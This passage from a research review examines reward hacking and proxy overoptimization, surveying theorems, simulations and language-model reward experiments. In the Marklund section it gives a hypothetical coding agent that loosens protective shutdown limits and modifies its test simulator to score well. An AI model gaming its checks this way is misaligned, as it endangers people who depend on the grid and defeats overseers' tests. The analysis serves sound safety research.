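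*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) makes a small but necessary correction to the theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. This condition fails when there are only two policies, for example, and every non-constant proxy then either agrees with V or reverses it.

Deterministic policies form a finite set, so the result covers the robot that never acts at random, but not a language model, which samples its text and whose probabilities change continuously during training. An unhackable proxy can also leave much of V unachieved. For example, the robot can get the highest score for cleaning the attic and bedroom while the kitchen stays dirty.

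Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove a version of Theorem 1 for an agent that has the right reward but plans with an imperfect model of the world. The model again puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are tied in the model or in reality. But the size of these reversals can be bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most one percentage point in total, and the effective planning horizon is at most 11 steps. Then if one policy's total reward is more than 1 higher than another's in the model, it cannot be more than 1 lower in reality.

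### Why hackability does not settle the question

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low U and a high V, even if no optimizer would find that policy. Their example is a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deployment.

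Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with V under a starting policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower V than the starting policy. If the chatbot's flattering, helpful and empty answers had true values of 1, 0 and 0.2, the pair would still be hackable in the strict sense but not in this one, because maximizing the proxy would also maximize V.

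An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe under unlimited optimization. Proving that most are unsafe requires showing that proxies like this one are rare or hard to specify.

### Information and two yardsticks

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show this by counting bits. Their model has the following parts:

- An outcome is a complete course of events, such as everything a coding agent observes while it runs a company's software.
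- V assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1.
- The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy.
- The designer chooses a proxy U, also a function of outcomes, before anyone knows the environment.
- The agent then learns the environment perfectly and follows the policy with the highest average U.

The mutual information between the proxy U and the true objective V measures, in bits, how much U reveals about V. If the designer answers k yes-or-no questions about V and the agent builds U from the answers alone, the mutual information is at most k bits. If the choice of pairs reveals nothing about V, a reward model trained only on 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses therefore conveys at most 100,000 bits about V, however large the model is. Other sources of information about V, such as text that describes what people value, can raise this limit.

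The first yardstick is the highest average V that a policy can achieve when chosen without any knowledge of V or the environment. Marklund and colleagues call this the contemporary value, written here as c. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.

The second yardstick, the primordial value p, is the average V when the agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes the best reward that can be chosen without any information about V or the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Let s be the standard deviation of V when the agent maximizes this best uninformed reward.

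Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if its average V is below a safety threshold τ, set anywhere between p + s/2 and c. Unlike catastrophic Goodhart, this does not require the proxy to grow without limit. In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid under a proxy that rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. The agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and modifies the simulator, which creates a risk of a major blackout.

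### The main theorem

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues gives the least information that a safe proxy must convey. Besides the setup above, it assumes that:

- The values of V for different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The range of results that the agent can bring about reveals nothing about V.
- Once V is known, the proxy reveals nothing further about the environment.
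- The primordial value p is at least zero.
- If several policies have the same proxy score, the agent chooses by a fixed ordering of their results, not of the policies themselves.

For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and average this over environments. Let a be the largest such average for any outcome. Write m for p + s/2. If the agent's average V is at least τ, then

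information ≥ (1/a) · [τ log₂(τ/m) + (1 − τ) log₂((1 − τ)/(1 − m))].

The bracket is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities τ and m. The table shows the bound for τ = 0.5.

| m | a | Least information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in a billion | 49 billion bits (6 gigabytes) |
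| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 1 in a million | A million terabytes |

Only the last row reaches the scale that Marklund and colleagues suggest for a coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes, since any particular one is probably out of reach. But a terabyte describes an outcome in full, while the bracket reflects only the information needed to find some acceptable outcome. If one outcome in a million were acceptable, about 20 bits would identify one. The theorem supports their estimate only if acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer than that.

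### Why each contingency costs bits

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simple case. Each outcome is safe (V = 1) with probability q and unsafe (V = 0) otherwise. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/a lists. The environment makes one list attainable, also at random, and the agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy score on that list.

1. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which list will be attainable, so its top choice has to be safe on most of the lists.
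2. A proxy with no information about V has a safe top choice on any given list with probability q. Raising this probability to x takes at least as many bits as the KL divergence between coins with probabilities x and q.
3. The lists contain different outcomes, whose values are independent, so information about one list says nothing about another. The costs add up.
4. The average of x over the lists must be at least τ. Because the divergence is convex, the total cost is lowest when every list has the same x.

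Suppose there are 1,000 lists and one outcome in 1,024 is safe. A proxy whose top choice is safe on every list must convey at least 10 bits per list, or 10,000 bits in all.

The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of all outcomes instead of lists. The agent cannot attain any outcome with an average probability above a, so it cannot rely on just a few high-ranked outcomes. At best, it gets each of the top 1/a outcomes equally often, and the proxy must contain information about all of them.

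### Goldilocks' law

A proxy that conveys very little can still be useful to a constrained agent. Marklund and colleagues start the agent at a random choice among the best uninformed policies, which gives an average V of c. The agent then optimizes the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from this starting point, and λ = 1/β measures the optimization pressure.

Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' law) requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that the starting policies sometimes differ in their true value. Then for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy conveying no more than that amount raises the average V above c at some positive λ.

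The proof defines the proxy as a weak copy of the true objective plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so U = ηV + noise. As λ rises from zero, the average V changes at a rate equal to the covariance between U and V among the starting policies. On average, the noise adds nothing to this covariance, which leaves η times the variance of V. This is positive, so a small enough λ improves on c.

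With η = 0.01, the proxy conveys at most 0.00007 bits per outcome. If the true values of the starting policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, V initially rises by 0.0001 per unit of λ.

The theorem doesn't establish how to choose λ, how large the gain can be or where V peaks. It also concerns a proxy built for the purpose. If an existing proxy's errors favor the worse starting policies, V may fall from the first step.

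Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no mathematical expression and the tail of the error is therefore unknown. They propose stopping optimization early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's size. Their argument is strongest when developers cannot measure V. With enough reliably labelled outputs, developers can estimate where best-of-n peaks, and a correct bound on the angle between U and V gives a safe stopping point. But developers would also need some information of this kind to choose the proposed safety margin.

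### Proxies that the theorem excludes

The theorem assumes that the proxy depends only on outcomes, and it would fail without that assumption. A proxy that judges actions directly could give the top score to the best uninformed policy, whatever happens afterwards. The agent would then achieve the contemporary value c, which is at or above the safety threshold, even though the proxy conveys zero bits about V. Marklund and colleagues accept this limit and give imitation of human actions as an example of judging actions. They study outcome-based rewards because an agent can then find a cure for cancer that no person knows how to demonstrate.

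Other proxies penalize change. One version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That comparison depends on the environment, so the designer could not have set the proxy in advance.

Another version compares the end of an outcome with its beginning, which the model does allow. The main reason to penalize change is that a world much like today's is more likely to be acceptable than a random arrangement of matter. But this is false under the theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

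Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption in Theorem 2, where outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same V, values are independent between groups, and a is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that a could stay just as small, because similar outcomes might all be attainable or all unattainable in a given environment.

This is doubtful for broad groups. Although an agent can rarely produce one exact history of an energy grid, it can almost always produce some history in which the grid runs much as it does now. If these histories form one group, a is close to 1. With τ = 0.5 and m = 0.001, the bound then falls to about 4 bits.

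As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, so that people don't have to plan for every environment in advance. But Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a separate lower bound on such communication, which means that no method can guarantee efficient agreement when there are too many tasks or too many agents.

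### Whether the gap between the yardsticks is realistic

The theorem is alarming only if c is far above p. Marklund and colleagues make this plausible by comparing a robot that falls over with a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal. But p depends on the best reward that someone could choose without specific information about V. If outcomes with little change are usually acceptable, someone could choose to reward little change, which would raise p and narrow or close the gap.

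The rule for breaking ties also matters. If the proxy gives every outcome the same score, an agent that stayed at its starting policy would achieve about c. The model's agent instead picks an outcome by the fixed ordering and uses all its knowledge of the environment to bring it about. Training a neural network on a constant reward has no such effect, because no behavior scores better than any other.

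The large gap therefore applies to an agent that always steers toward some particular outcome, even when its reward gives it no reason to. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training today's systems early and deploy them with fixed parameters, and that these systems do not explicitly optimize such an objective after deployment. They leave open whether these systems might still behave as if they did.

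## Simulations where the true objective is known

The proofs establish that V can fall under optimization. Simulations can add how often it falls in a chosen set of problems.

### A survey of random environments

Karwowski and colleagues drew small reinforcement learning problems of four kinds:

- Grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where two opposite corners end the run. In one version, a random path between these corners carries no penalty.
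- Grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, where an agent that moves next to the cliff may slip off it.
- Random environments with up to 512 states, where a random table determines where each action leads.
- Trees, where each action leads down a branch, and half of the final leaves send the agent back to the root.

For each problem they drew two random lists of rewards and set a fraction of the entries to zero. The first list served as V. Each proxy was a blend of V and the second list, W:

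U = (1 − m) · V + m · W, with m between 0 and 1.

The ten blends for each problem ranged from close to V to nearly unrelated to it.

Each of the 15,200 proxies was optimized with two methods, giving 30,400 data points. Both methods started from random behavior and became more decisive as the optimization pressure rose. V fell from its highest level in 19.3% of the data points.

That percentage depends heavily on the mixture of near and distant proxies. In separate runs, V peaked earlier and fell further when the angle between U and V was larger. The percentage would probably have been lower if the survey had covered only the closest proxies, and higher if it had covered only the most distant ones.

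How often V falls also depends on what counts as a fall. The survey counted falls of any size, as well as proxies that lowered V from the first step. Most falls were small. In the separate runs, the average fall was between about 0.5% and 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies, counting runs without a fall as zero.

Developers choose proxies that work in familiar situations, not random blends of the true objective with something else, so the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often a developer's proxy will fail.

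Comparisons within the simulations depend less on the mixture. The number of states had no detectable effect on the size of the fall, so there is no sign that the problem disappears in larger environments. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger falls. The reported correlation with the number of actions was −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, although the paper calls this effect surprisingly significant.

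### What early stopping cost

Karwowski and colleagues then tested their stopping rule, which ends optimization when the proxy's gain per unit of movement becomes too small. The rule prevented every fall in V, but the simulation could calculate the exact angle between U and V, which developers usually can't do.

The rule also gave up a lot of true reward. The table shows the loss compared with optimizing the proxy fully, averaged over the two optimization methods, which gave similar results.

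| Environment | Average loss of V | Median loss of V |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 43% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Ordinary grid | 30% | 21% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

The rule caused almost no loss in half of the random environments, but a loss of more than 71% in a quarter of the cliff grids. In every kind of environment, stopping early gave a higher V than full optimization in some runs.

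Even when V would have fallen, stopping early often missed a gain larger than the fall it prevented. A line fitted to those runs suggests that the rule typically helped only when the fall would have exceeded about a fifth of V's range, although individual runs varied widely. The rule therefore makes most sense where a fall in V would be much worse than a missed gain of the same size.

### A recommender that misjudges its users

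The survey covers many problems but has little on how badly a single choice can go wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a company that uses a flawed model of its users to choose a recommendation algorithm.

Each item of content is a number, and so is the user's preference. The user starts with an intrinsic preference of 0.2, but each item they consume pulls their preference toward it. After t items, their preference is

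(k · 0.2 + sum of the items so far) / (k + t).

A small k means the user is easily influenced. The true value is k = 5, but the company's model assumes k = 50. After ten items, the model gives the intrinsic preference 83% of the weight, when its true weight is 33%.

After each item, the user says whether they want a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves ω/t in that direction. Candidate algorithms differ only in the step size ω. Satisfaction with an item is 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the item and the user's current preference. V is the satisfaction over 100 items with k = 5, and U is the same with k = 50.

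Among 100,000 random values of ω, the correlation between U and V was 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy score had ω = 0.19 and a true value of 986. The highest true value was 56,539, at ω = 0.31, so choosing by the proxy achieved less than 2% of the maximum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang connect this result to a heavy-tailed error and to the feedback between the algorithm and its user. The satisfaction formula probably contributes too, because it greatly magnifies small differences in how closely an item matches the user's preference. An item that misses the preference by 0.1 earns about 100 points, compared with about 9,100 for a miss of 0.01 and about 91,000 for a miss of 0.001. If the formula gave near misses more similar scores, the same mistake about k might have reduced satisfaction much less.

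The simulation also doesn't measure the harm of addiction, because V rewards content that matches the user's current preference, including any part of it that the algorithm created. The loss comes from the wrong value of k. The paper doesn't report the average of V over the candidates, so it is unclear whether 986 is below the baseline. It describes the example as suggestive, not compelling.

### A log-normal error and a doubtful second rise

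Simulations and numerical calculations can also mislead when they reach very rare outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not find a formula for V when the goal is uniform on [0, 1] and the error is log-normal (its logarithm is normal), so they calculated the curve numerically. With a median error of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, V rose, fell and then rose again above its first peak. They compared this to "double descent", a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again as training continues.

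The second rise can't last. A log-normal error is subexponential and V is bounded, so by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, V must return to its baseline of 0.5.

The hazard rate, which determines how strongly selection favors high values of V, indicates that the second rise doesn't happen. *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* (Sweet, 1990) shows that this rate starts at zero, rises to a single maximum and then declines very slowly to zero. Here the maximum is at an error of about 2.45. Once the threshold exceeds 3.45, even an outcome with V = 1 needs an error beyond that maximum. Raising the threshold further then always weakens the preference for high V, so the average can only fall.

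Direct calculation gives one peak and a long decline:

| Threshold t | Share of outcomes kept | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 3.2 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.78 |
| 100 | Fewer than 1 in 10⁸¹ | 0.57 |
| Limit | None | 0.50 |

Rounding probably causes the second rise. The paper calculates the chance that the error exceeds x by subtracting a number close to 1 from 1. Once that number is within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, a computer using standard precision rounds it to exactly 1, and the calculated chance becomes zero. This happens when x is about 4 with the printed formula, which omits a factor of √2, and when x is about 7 with that factor included.

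Just past this point, outcomes with a low V seem to have no chance of passing the threshold, while those with a high V still have some, so the calculated average climbs toward 1. This would also explain why, when the paper used a much smaller error with a standard deviation of 1/16, V rose quickly, slowed down and sped up again without falling. With that error, the rounding would begin before the hazard rate reaches its maximum.

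El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned that very small numbers seemed to make their results noisy. As a check, they replaced the continuous range of V with equally spaced values, and the second rise remained. But this check changes only how the computer adds up the outcomes. If it used the same formula for the chance of a large error, it would repeat the same mistake.

### One proxy, three optimizers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares ways of optimizing the same proxy in a model with five possible outputs. Having so few outputs avoids both sampling error and extreme tails.

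| Output | Base probability | True objective V | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The baseline is 0.3085.

The first optimizer is best-of-n, with up to 4,096 samples. The second, a simplified model of fine-tuning, finds the best policy under a KL penalty, with β as low as 0.05. The third, a model of rewriting a chatbot's prompt, can only shift probability along a fixed scale from a to e. It multiplies the probabilities by exp(−s), 1, exp(s), exp(1.5s) and exp(2s), choosing the s between −2 and 2 that gives the highest proxy score. Wahi does not claim that real prompts work this way.

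The next table shows the results, including some values calculated from the model's formulas that the paper doesn't report.

| Optimizer | Highest V, proxy A | V at strongest setting, proxy A | V at strongest setting, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, the average V for best-of-n is

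0.1 + 0.3 · 0.995ⁿ + 0.5 · 0.96ⁿ − 0.4 · 0.8ⁿ − 0.5 · 0.5ⁿ.

The true objective V peaks at n = 8 samples and is below the baseline from n = 87. At first, extra samples mostly replace a and b with c, the best output. Later they replace c with d and e. Weakening the KL penalty has a similar effect. V peaks at a β of about 0.16, and at β = 0.05, 80% of the outputs are d or e.

The location and height of the peak therefore depend on the optimizer as well as the proxy. Optimizers can also produce different values of V at about the same proxy score and KL divergence, so a developer who monitored only those two quantities would not notice the difference. Best-of-9, the KL penalty with β = 0.16 and the prompt at its limit all reach a proxy score of about 0.79 and a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats. V is 0.68 for best-of-9 and 0.67 for the KL penalty, but only 0.60 for the prompt, which produces more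 of output e.

Under proxy A, the prompt does best at the strongest settings because the limit on s stops it early. If s could go up to 3, V would fall to 0.52. The comparison of final values depends on where Wahi chose to end each range, since enough pressure would bring V down to 0.10 under any of the three methods.

Under proxy B, V falls from the start with every method, and the prompt's limit gives little protection. Output a is already common, so even a restricted optimizer can easily produce more of it. At the strongest settings, the KL penalty achieves a higher proxy score and a higher V than the prompt.

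Under the base distribution, the correlation with V is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B, so testing ordinary outputs would reveal the fault in proxy B but not the one in proxy A.

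## Experiments and measurements on language-model rewards

Simulations can use an exact true objective V, but experiments on language models need a substitute for it.

### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard substitute in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. An experiment of this kind has four steps:

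1. The gold model compares pairs of answers, as human judges would.
2. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these comparisons.
3. They optimize a language model's answers against the proxy, with more and more pressure.
4. They score the resulting answers with the gold model.

Gold scores are easy to compute, so researchers can plot V at every level of optimization pressure. But the proxy learns from comparisons that reflect V itself, apart from any random noise researchers add. The design therefore leaves out biases that real judges may share, such as a liking for flattery.

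Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each way of optimizing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The rise in V above the baseline was close to

d · (A − B · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (A − B · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

A and B are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, V peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to the baseline at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If V peaks at 2 nats (about 19 samples), it returns to the baseline at 8 nats (about 8,100 samples). For reinforcement learning, V returns to the baseline at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

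These formulas describe data and do not follow from a theory. The second formula must fail very close to the starting model. Its slope there is infinite, but a normally distributed V can rise at most in proportion to d.

If V and the error X were independent and normal, the optimal policy under a KL penalty would raise V in proportion to d. The constant B would then be zero and V would never fall, so these assumptions cannot explain a positive B.

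### How much preference data is worth

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, gives one. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and calculated V under best-of-n for n up to 8,192.

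The table shows how well four formulas with two free constants fit the highest V that each of ten proxies reached. Each proxy has 0.6 billion parameters and learned from comparisons without noise. M is the number of comparisons.

| The peak of V grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

More data therefore helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. The first two rows are too close to tell apart because √(ln M) and ln M are almost linear functions of each other over this range of M. However, the square-root version fit significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise. With random noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, ln M fit the smallest proxy slightly better. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, R² for the square-root version ran from 0.947 to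 0.992, a wider range than the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract.

The formula comes from a model in which the true values of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the rise in V:

- A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about any other answer. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the best known relevant answer exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

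The smaller of the two limits applies. Once the divergence K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimization finds nothing more, so developers should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of their data. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The good fit supports this model less strongly than it appears to. In the model, a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared, but every test answer in the experiment was new, so all of the proxy's success came from generalizing. The model can represent such generalization only loosely, through p. The gold scores were also not normally distributed for any of the four prompts that the researchers examined, since all four distributions leaned toward low values.

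Unlike the original experiments, the new ones varied the amount of data but did not train any policy by reinforcement learning. They instead used best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, and both gave the same pattern. It remains unknown whether the formula also holds for trained policies or for human judges.

### Tests of HedgeTune

If V has a peak, a developer would like to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n from a sample of proxy and true scores, and tested it in two settings.

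The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The proxy matched the true score except among the top-scoring summaries, where a higher true score meant a lower proxy score. A chosen summary counted as a success if it beat a random one by at least 10%. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β already did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

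The second setting followed the gold-reward design. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% of the labels wrong. Four training runs for each combination produced 32 proxies. Each scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

In some runs, V rose and then fell as n grew, and this was more pronounced when the labels were noisy or the data scarce. In these runs, HedgeTune found the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the same maximum V and then stayed nearly level. In other runs, V fell from the second sample on, so it was best not to select at all. In a few, V fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n.

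The single-peak theorem also allows a single low point, as in that last pattern. HedgeTune would then return the worst n, so a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting the answer.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy's errors may appear early if it is trained on more data, so that V declines from the start instead of first rising misleadingly. But in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, more data steadily raised the peak. The proxies in that paper were at least 13 times as large, which may explain the difference.

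### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements of how heavy the tails of language-model rewards are. They scored two sorts of text with two open reward models:

| Reward model | Texts | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | About normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Slight lean toward high scores, tail unclear |
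| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 7B-chat | About normal, with a lean toward low scores |

The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest values to a cutoff. For a power law, the estimate settles at a fixed number as the cutoff moves. On random text, Starling's estimate stayed around 0.20 for the highest scores, which would correspond to a tail proportional to 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. A single outlier in another plot also suggested a heavy tail. On text that Llama wrote, the estimate never settled, and the other plots suggested a light tail.

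The third row matters most, because the theorems are about the tail of the score distribution under the starting model, and developers don't start from a model that writes random tokens. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that Starling's scores are probably light-tailed under the kind of starting model developers use.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts too rare to turn up in a sample of 16,000. The best text they found scored only modestly above average and was extremely unlikely under the starting model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the starting model by 13.35 nats, as much as a policy that kept only the top one in 630,000 of that model's outputs.

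The paper reports a gain of 0.0257 from such a policy. But its printed scores, 2.2377 for the best text and 0.3329 for the average, give a gain of 0.019. The reported gain would be correct if the average were −0.3329, so the paper probably omits a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for so much divergence, so the conclusion stands. But the search covered only a small part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

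### Light tails and a falling true objective

These measurements conflict with the gold-reward experiments, in which Gao and colleagues saw V fall. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, and V should keep rising when the errors are light-tailed and independent.

Gui and colleagues prove that, for every n, another sample never lowers expected V if the errors are independent and have a log-concave density, one whose logarithm never curves upward, such as a normal or exponential density. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues describe only the limit of infinite pressure, but that does not explain why the experiments disagree with them, since the result of Gui and colleagues holds for every n. At least one assumption must therefore be false in the experiments.

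Kwa and colleagues think it is independence. Texts with a large error may have features that the reward model likes and people dislike, so that the most overrated answers are also bad ones. As the theorems on dependent errors show, V can then fall even if every error is light-tailed. They offer this as an explanation still to be tested, and they list two alternatives:

- A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models after all.
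- OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

The first alternative, a heavy tail so rare that 16,000 samples miss it, cannot explain a fall in V at small n. The bound on faults among the top-scoring outputs limits the drop such a tail can cause at n = 32 to about 0.2% of V's range. The tail could still explain a fall under reinforcement learning at high divergence, where very rare texts can become common.

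The second alternative might be true of OpenAI's models, but it cannot be the full explanation, because Khalaf and colleagues saw V fall with small proxies they had trained themselves, and other researchers have since seen the same with public reward models.

Gui and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set the error's tail and its dependence on V separately. V was uniform, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and n went up to 512. As the limit theorems predict, V always rose with independent normal errors and levelled off with errors from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential. With errors from a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail, V fell within 512 samples when the tail was proportional to 1/x⁶ or heavier. With a tail of 1/x³⁰, V rose throughout, although it must eventually return to the baseline.

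They then made normal errors larger for outcomes with a low V. In four of six such settings, V rose and then fell, and in the worst it ended lower than under random selection. The proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly in one of those four. So light-tailed errors can do a great deal of harm when they are largest for bad outcomes, while a heavy tail may do none at any n a developer would use.

### An audit of the highest-scoring answers

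To see which case applies in practice, Gui and colleagues measured tail calibration, which is whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are truly better than average. This requires true scores as well, so they used tasks where a program can check the answer.

The main data cover 65 combinations of 13 public reward models and five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions), with 32 answers to each prompt. For each combination, the measure is the average correctness of the four highest-scoring answers minus the average correctness of all 32. This difference should be positive.

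It was negative in six combinations, all in programming. There, wrong programs were more common among the top-scoring answers than among all answers. The table shows the four cases where Gui and colleagues found the clearest losses.

| Reward model | Best n for programming | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 percentage points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
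| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Eurus is the only reward model whose results improve and then decline, as in the gold-reward experiments. With the other three, taking even a second sample made results worse. One of those three, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size did not prevent the problem.

The Starling result bears on the conflict because Kwa and colleagues found light tails in a Starling reward model of the same size when it scored text from a chat model. If the tails are also light for programs, a heavy tail cannot explain the Starling model's failure here. Measuring the tails and the failure on the same answers would settle this, but nobody has published both measurements.

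Gui and colleagues tested whether developers can use tail calibration as an advance warning. They split each combination's prompts in half. If the top answers in one half were worse than average, they chose a limit on n from that half and tried it on the other. They used each half once for choosing, which gave 130 tests. A limit chosen this way clearly helped in nine of them.

They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to compare three ways of predicting these nine cases. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the limit helped above a random case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

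| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Poor tail calibration | 0.983 |
| Low accuracy in ranking pairs of answers | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores, ignoring correctness | 0.355 |

The last row favors the explanation of Kwa and colleagues, because the relation between score and correctness helped to find the failures and the shape of the score distribution did not. The first two rows are less impressive than they seem, because eight of the nine cases were in programming. Flagging every programming test, without knowing anything about the reward models, would give an AUC of 0.87. The near tie between the first two rows also contradicts the idea that ordinary ranking accuracy cannot detect the problem, at least in these data.

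Compared with always using 32 samples, the limits raised correctness by an average of just under one percentage point across all 65 combinations, and by nine points in the six bad ones. Soft best-of-n did about as well in both comparisons. These results apply only up to 32 samples.

A reward model that works as a proxy can become a bad one when its input changes. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and used reward models to select among them. When one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored each answer together with its problem, the correctness of the selected answers showed no clear decline as the number of samples grew. When it scored the answer alone, correctness peaked at 4 samples and then fell by 6 percentage points by 256. The answer-only format also changed the layout of the conversation, and the clear decline disappeared when the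 researchers kept the original layout and masked the problem. The layout may therefore have mattered more than the missing information.

### Tail estimates for each prompt

Kwa and colleagues pooled texts with different beginnings, which could hide differences between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a separate tail for each prompt and use it to decide how aggressively to select.

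The method first rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It then assumes that the chance of a score within a small distance g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ), and estimates κ from the highest scores with a version of the Hill estimator. At κ = 1, about one answer in ten scores within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with about one in ten billion at κ = 0.1.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but a large κ means that many answers score near the top of a bounded scale, which is different from the heavy tail in the theorems.

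Their method picks an answer at random from the n samples, with a weight of

(1 + (k − 1) · U/β)^(1/(k − 1)), where k = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

The constant κ₀ marks the middle of the range. When κ is small, k is close to 1 and the weight is close to exp(U/β), as in soft best-of-n. When κ is large, k is close to 2 and the weight is close to 1 + U/β, as in inference-time pessimism. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule. The method therefore favors high-scoring answers more strongly when high scores are rare than when they are common.

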